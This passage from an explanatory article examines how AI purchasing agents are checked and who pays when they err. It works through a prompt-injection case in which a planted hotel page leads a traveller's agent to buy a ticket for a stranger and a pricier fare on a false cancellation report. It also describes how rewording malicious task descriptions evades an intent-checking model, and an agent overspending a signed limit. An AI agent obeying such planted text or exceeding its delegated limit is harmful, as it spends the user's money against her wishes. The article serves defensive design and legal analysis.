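3. *After each call*, the service blocks any output whose type isn't on a list of permitted types.

The first check includes an override because the model tends to mistake a change of topic for a contradiction. This creates a gap, since the override also applies to a harmful description that happens to contain "verify".

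Patil tested the design on 516 invented scenarios, of which 150 were attacks and 366 were legitimate tasks:

| Checks in use | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Intent only, standard model | 13.3% |
| Intent only, retrained model | 88.3% |
| API calls only | 86.7% |
| Output types only | 13.3% |
| API calls and output types | 100% |
| All three | 100% |

The reported rate of false alarms was zero in every case. But the two fixed lists already caught all 150 attacks, so the intent check caught no additional ones. Patil acknowledges this and says the check is useful because it stops some attacks before the agent gets a token. The 88.3% figure probably doesn't describe these 150 attacks, because no whole number out of 150 gives that percentage and it matches the result of a separate test on 190 examples of government delegations.

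Since the lists caught everything, every attack in the test must have involved either a forbidden call or a forbidden type of output. The stranger's ticket involves neither, because buying a ticket is a permitted call and a booking confirmation is a permitted output. Patil writes that an attack with a permitted call, a permitted output and a harmless description would succeed. Patil also acknowledges designing each attack so that at least one of the checks could catch it. Later tests with other attack strategies, and with a live agent running on GPT-4o-mini, also gave perfect scores, but the objection still applies.

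The guarantees also assume that nobody has taken over the central service or tampered with its language model, and that at least one agent in each chain is honest. Patil used a program to explore 2.7 million possible states of the design and found no violation of the fixed rules. That is good evidence that the rules are consistent, but the program didn't test the intent check.

### When a language model checks the intent

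When Patil reworded malicious descriptions to sound harmless, the intent check alone caught only 13% of them. The model in this check only classifies sentences, so planted instructions can't redirect it. But it can still misclassify a sentence, and that sentence comes from the agent being checked. If Ana's agent has mistaken the stranger's name for part of her request, it will honestly describe its task as buying the ticket she asked for.

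Patil also wrote eight descriptions that could each be innocent or harmful. One was "Cross-reference applicant data with external databases", which might mean detecting fraud or carrying out unauthorised surveillance. The standard model flagged none of the eight, and the retrained one flagged at most two. A better model might not help much, here or with Ana's $590 ticket, because the wording would be the same whether the purpose was innocent or harmful.

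A larger language model could use more of the context, but it might also follow instructions hidden there. South and colleagues warn that an attacker could get a language model to accept a broader policy than the user intended. Adding a second model to check the agent protects less if the same text fools both. Suppose a planted page fools the agent one time in 50 and the checker one time in 10. If the failures are independent, one attack in 500 gets through. If every page that fools the agent also fools the checker, the rate is still one in 50.

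One precaution is to show the checker only Ana's instruction and the finished order. The checker would then have a good chance of detecting that the ticket was for somebody else, and the hotel page could influence it only through the order itself. But it couldn't verify that the $480 flight had really been cancelled without reading other pages, which might also be false.

Another approach is to track where each piece of information came from. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes two systems, CaMeL and Fides, that do this and apply rules before the agent uses a tool. Such a system could refuse to take a passenger's name from a hotel page. The survey distinguishes information that helps an agent choose within its permission from an instruction that would widen that permission. For example, a trusted directory may supply an approved recipient's address, but a retrieved document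 must not add another recipient.

Restricting the form of an answer doesn't achieve this. In the survey's example, a workflow asks a source whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". One word from the wrong source could still release confidential data. Ana's system would need a rule about who may report a cancelled flight. Accepting such reports only from the airline concerned would prevent the $590 purchase, but if the system also accepted them from a fare-comparison site, an attacker could plant the claim there.

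Ana can check the order herself. The identity company iProov has released open-source software, HAPS (Human Approval and Presence Specification), to confirm that a live person approved a specific action. According to Biometric Update, iProov's chief technology officer told a conference that a passkey alone can't show whether a human or an agent gave the approval. Ana would probably refuse a ticket in a stranger's name, unless she had approved so many prompts that she no longer read them. She might well approve the $590 ticket, because she doesn't know about the $480 flight either.

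### What a signed record proves in a dispute

Suppose Ana notices the stranger's ticket after the flight has left and wants her $590 back. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that such disputes will often depend on which party can prove its account of events. The airline can use the signed statement and order to show that Ana granted a permission that covered the order.

The airline needs this evidence less if the law already protects sellers who rely on appearances. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a principal can be responsible for an act she never allowed if a reasonable outsider would think the agent was allowed to do it. South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation reduces the need for the doctrine, because the airline can check what Ana permitted. Verifiable delegation should also make the doctrine harder for the airline to use, because an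 airline that has received a signed $600 limit can't easily claim that a $640 purchase looked authorised.

Ana's case against the travel company is different. She never asked for a ticket for somebody else, and the statement's missing passenger line may be the company's mistake if its software wrote the statement from her sentence. To show this, she needs her original sentence as well as the signed statement. She also needs a record of what the agent read, because the signatures don't show whether the order came from a hotel page, a fault in the model or an employee. The company probably holds that record, so a copy it couldn't alter would help her more than another signature on the order.

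A token from SentinelAgent would be weaker evidence in court than Ana's statement. Patil's SentinelAgent prototype signs tokens with a shared secret, the method used for macaroons, so whoever runs the central service could have created the token afterwards.

Honest signatures also protect the airline. Some customers claim a refund for a purchase they wanted, which the payments industry calls *friendly fraud*. If Ana had asked for a ticket for a friend and later denied it, a statement naming the friend would show her purpose, which the signed order wouldn't.

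### Who pays

The existing law on payments doesn't mention AI agents. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's alert, works out how the US rules would apply, and the answer depends on how the customer pays:

| Payment | When the customer is bound | If the agent exceeded its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's bank account | She gave the agent her credentials so that it could make payments | The law still presumes that she authorised the transfer |
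| Consumer credit card | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | She is arguably bound, but she can dispute goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed |
| Wire transfer or commercial payment | The bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | The payment generally binds her |

On this reading, a signed $600 limit may help Ana little in a dispute with her bank. If she pays from her bank account and the agent spends $640, the law still presumes that she authorised the payment. Her position would be stronger if she had told the bank beforehand that she had withdrawn the agent's permission. With a credit card, she has more room to dispute the purchase, and the merchant usually bears the loss if she wins. The $590 ticket in her own name would be hard to dispute, because the airline delivered what the agent ordered.

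Banks often can't see the limit, so a bank may know what an agent spent without knowing what the shopper authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (November 2026) reported on a banking conference where panellists discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated.

The card networks have begun to address this in their own rules. Visa now requires companies that let users buy through agents to register with it, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what she delegated, and keep records of each transaction. If these rules cover Ana's travel company, it has to keep much of the evidence she would need. Following them will probably protect the company from Visa's penalties, but Ana could still sue it for exceeding her instructions. The law firm considers disputes between a user and the company behind her agent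 to be the kind that current law leaves unresolved.

South and colleagues discuss two other possible sources of law. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for what its website's chatbot had told a customer, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was separate from the airline. The ruling supports making companies answer for what their software does. But that chatbot spoke for the company that ran it, whereas Ana's agent runs on the travel company's computers and acts for Ana, so a court could reasonably hold either Ana or the travel company responsible.

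The other source is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. Under the Act, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one of them doesn't follow it, the other may be able to avoid the effects of an error that the procedure would have caught. If Ana's airline had agreed to check signed limits and then sold the $640 ticket without doing so, she might be able to cancel the sale. This wouldn't help with the stranger's ticket, because the airline did follow the procedure.

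In *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, Juniper Research analyst Michael Greenwood finds no regulation specific to purchases by agents and no definitive ruling on who is responsible for mistaken ones. Greenwood sees a case for holding the customer, the agent's side or the merchant responsible. The Ninth Circuit's decision in Amazon v. Perplexity concerned laws on access to computers, so it doesn't settle who is responsible.

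Greenwood wants regulation to specify which checks a merchant must make to avoid liability. If the required checks included asking the customer before issuing a ticket in somebody else's name, an airline that skipped this step would have to refund Ana's $590. Such checks wouldn't help her recover the $110 she overpaid because of a false report about another airline's flights. To recover that, she would have to show that the travel company should have built an agent that didn't rely on the page containing the report.
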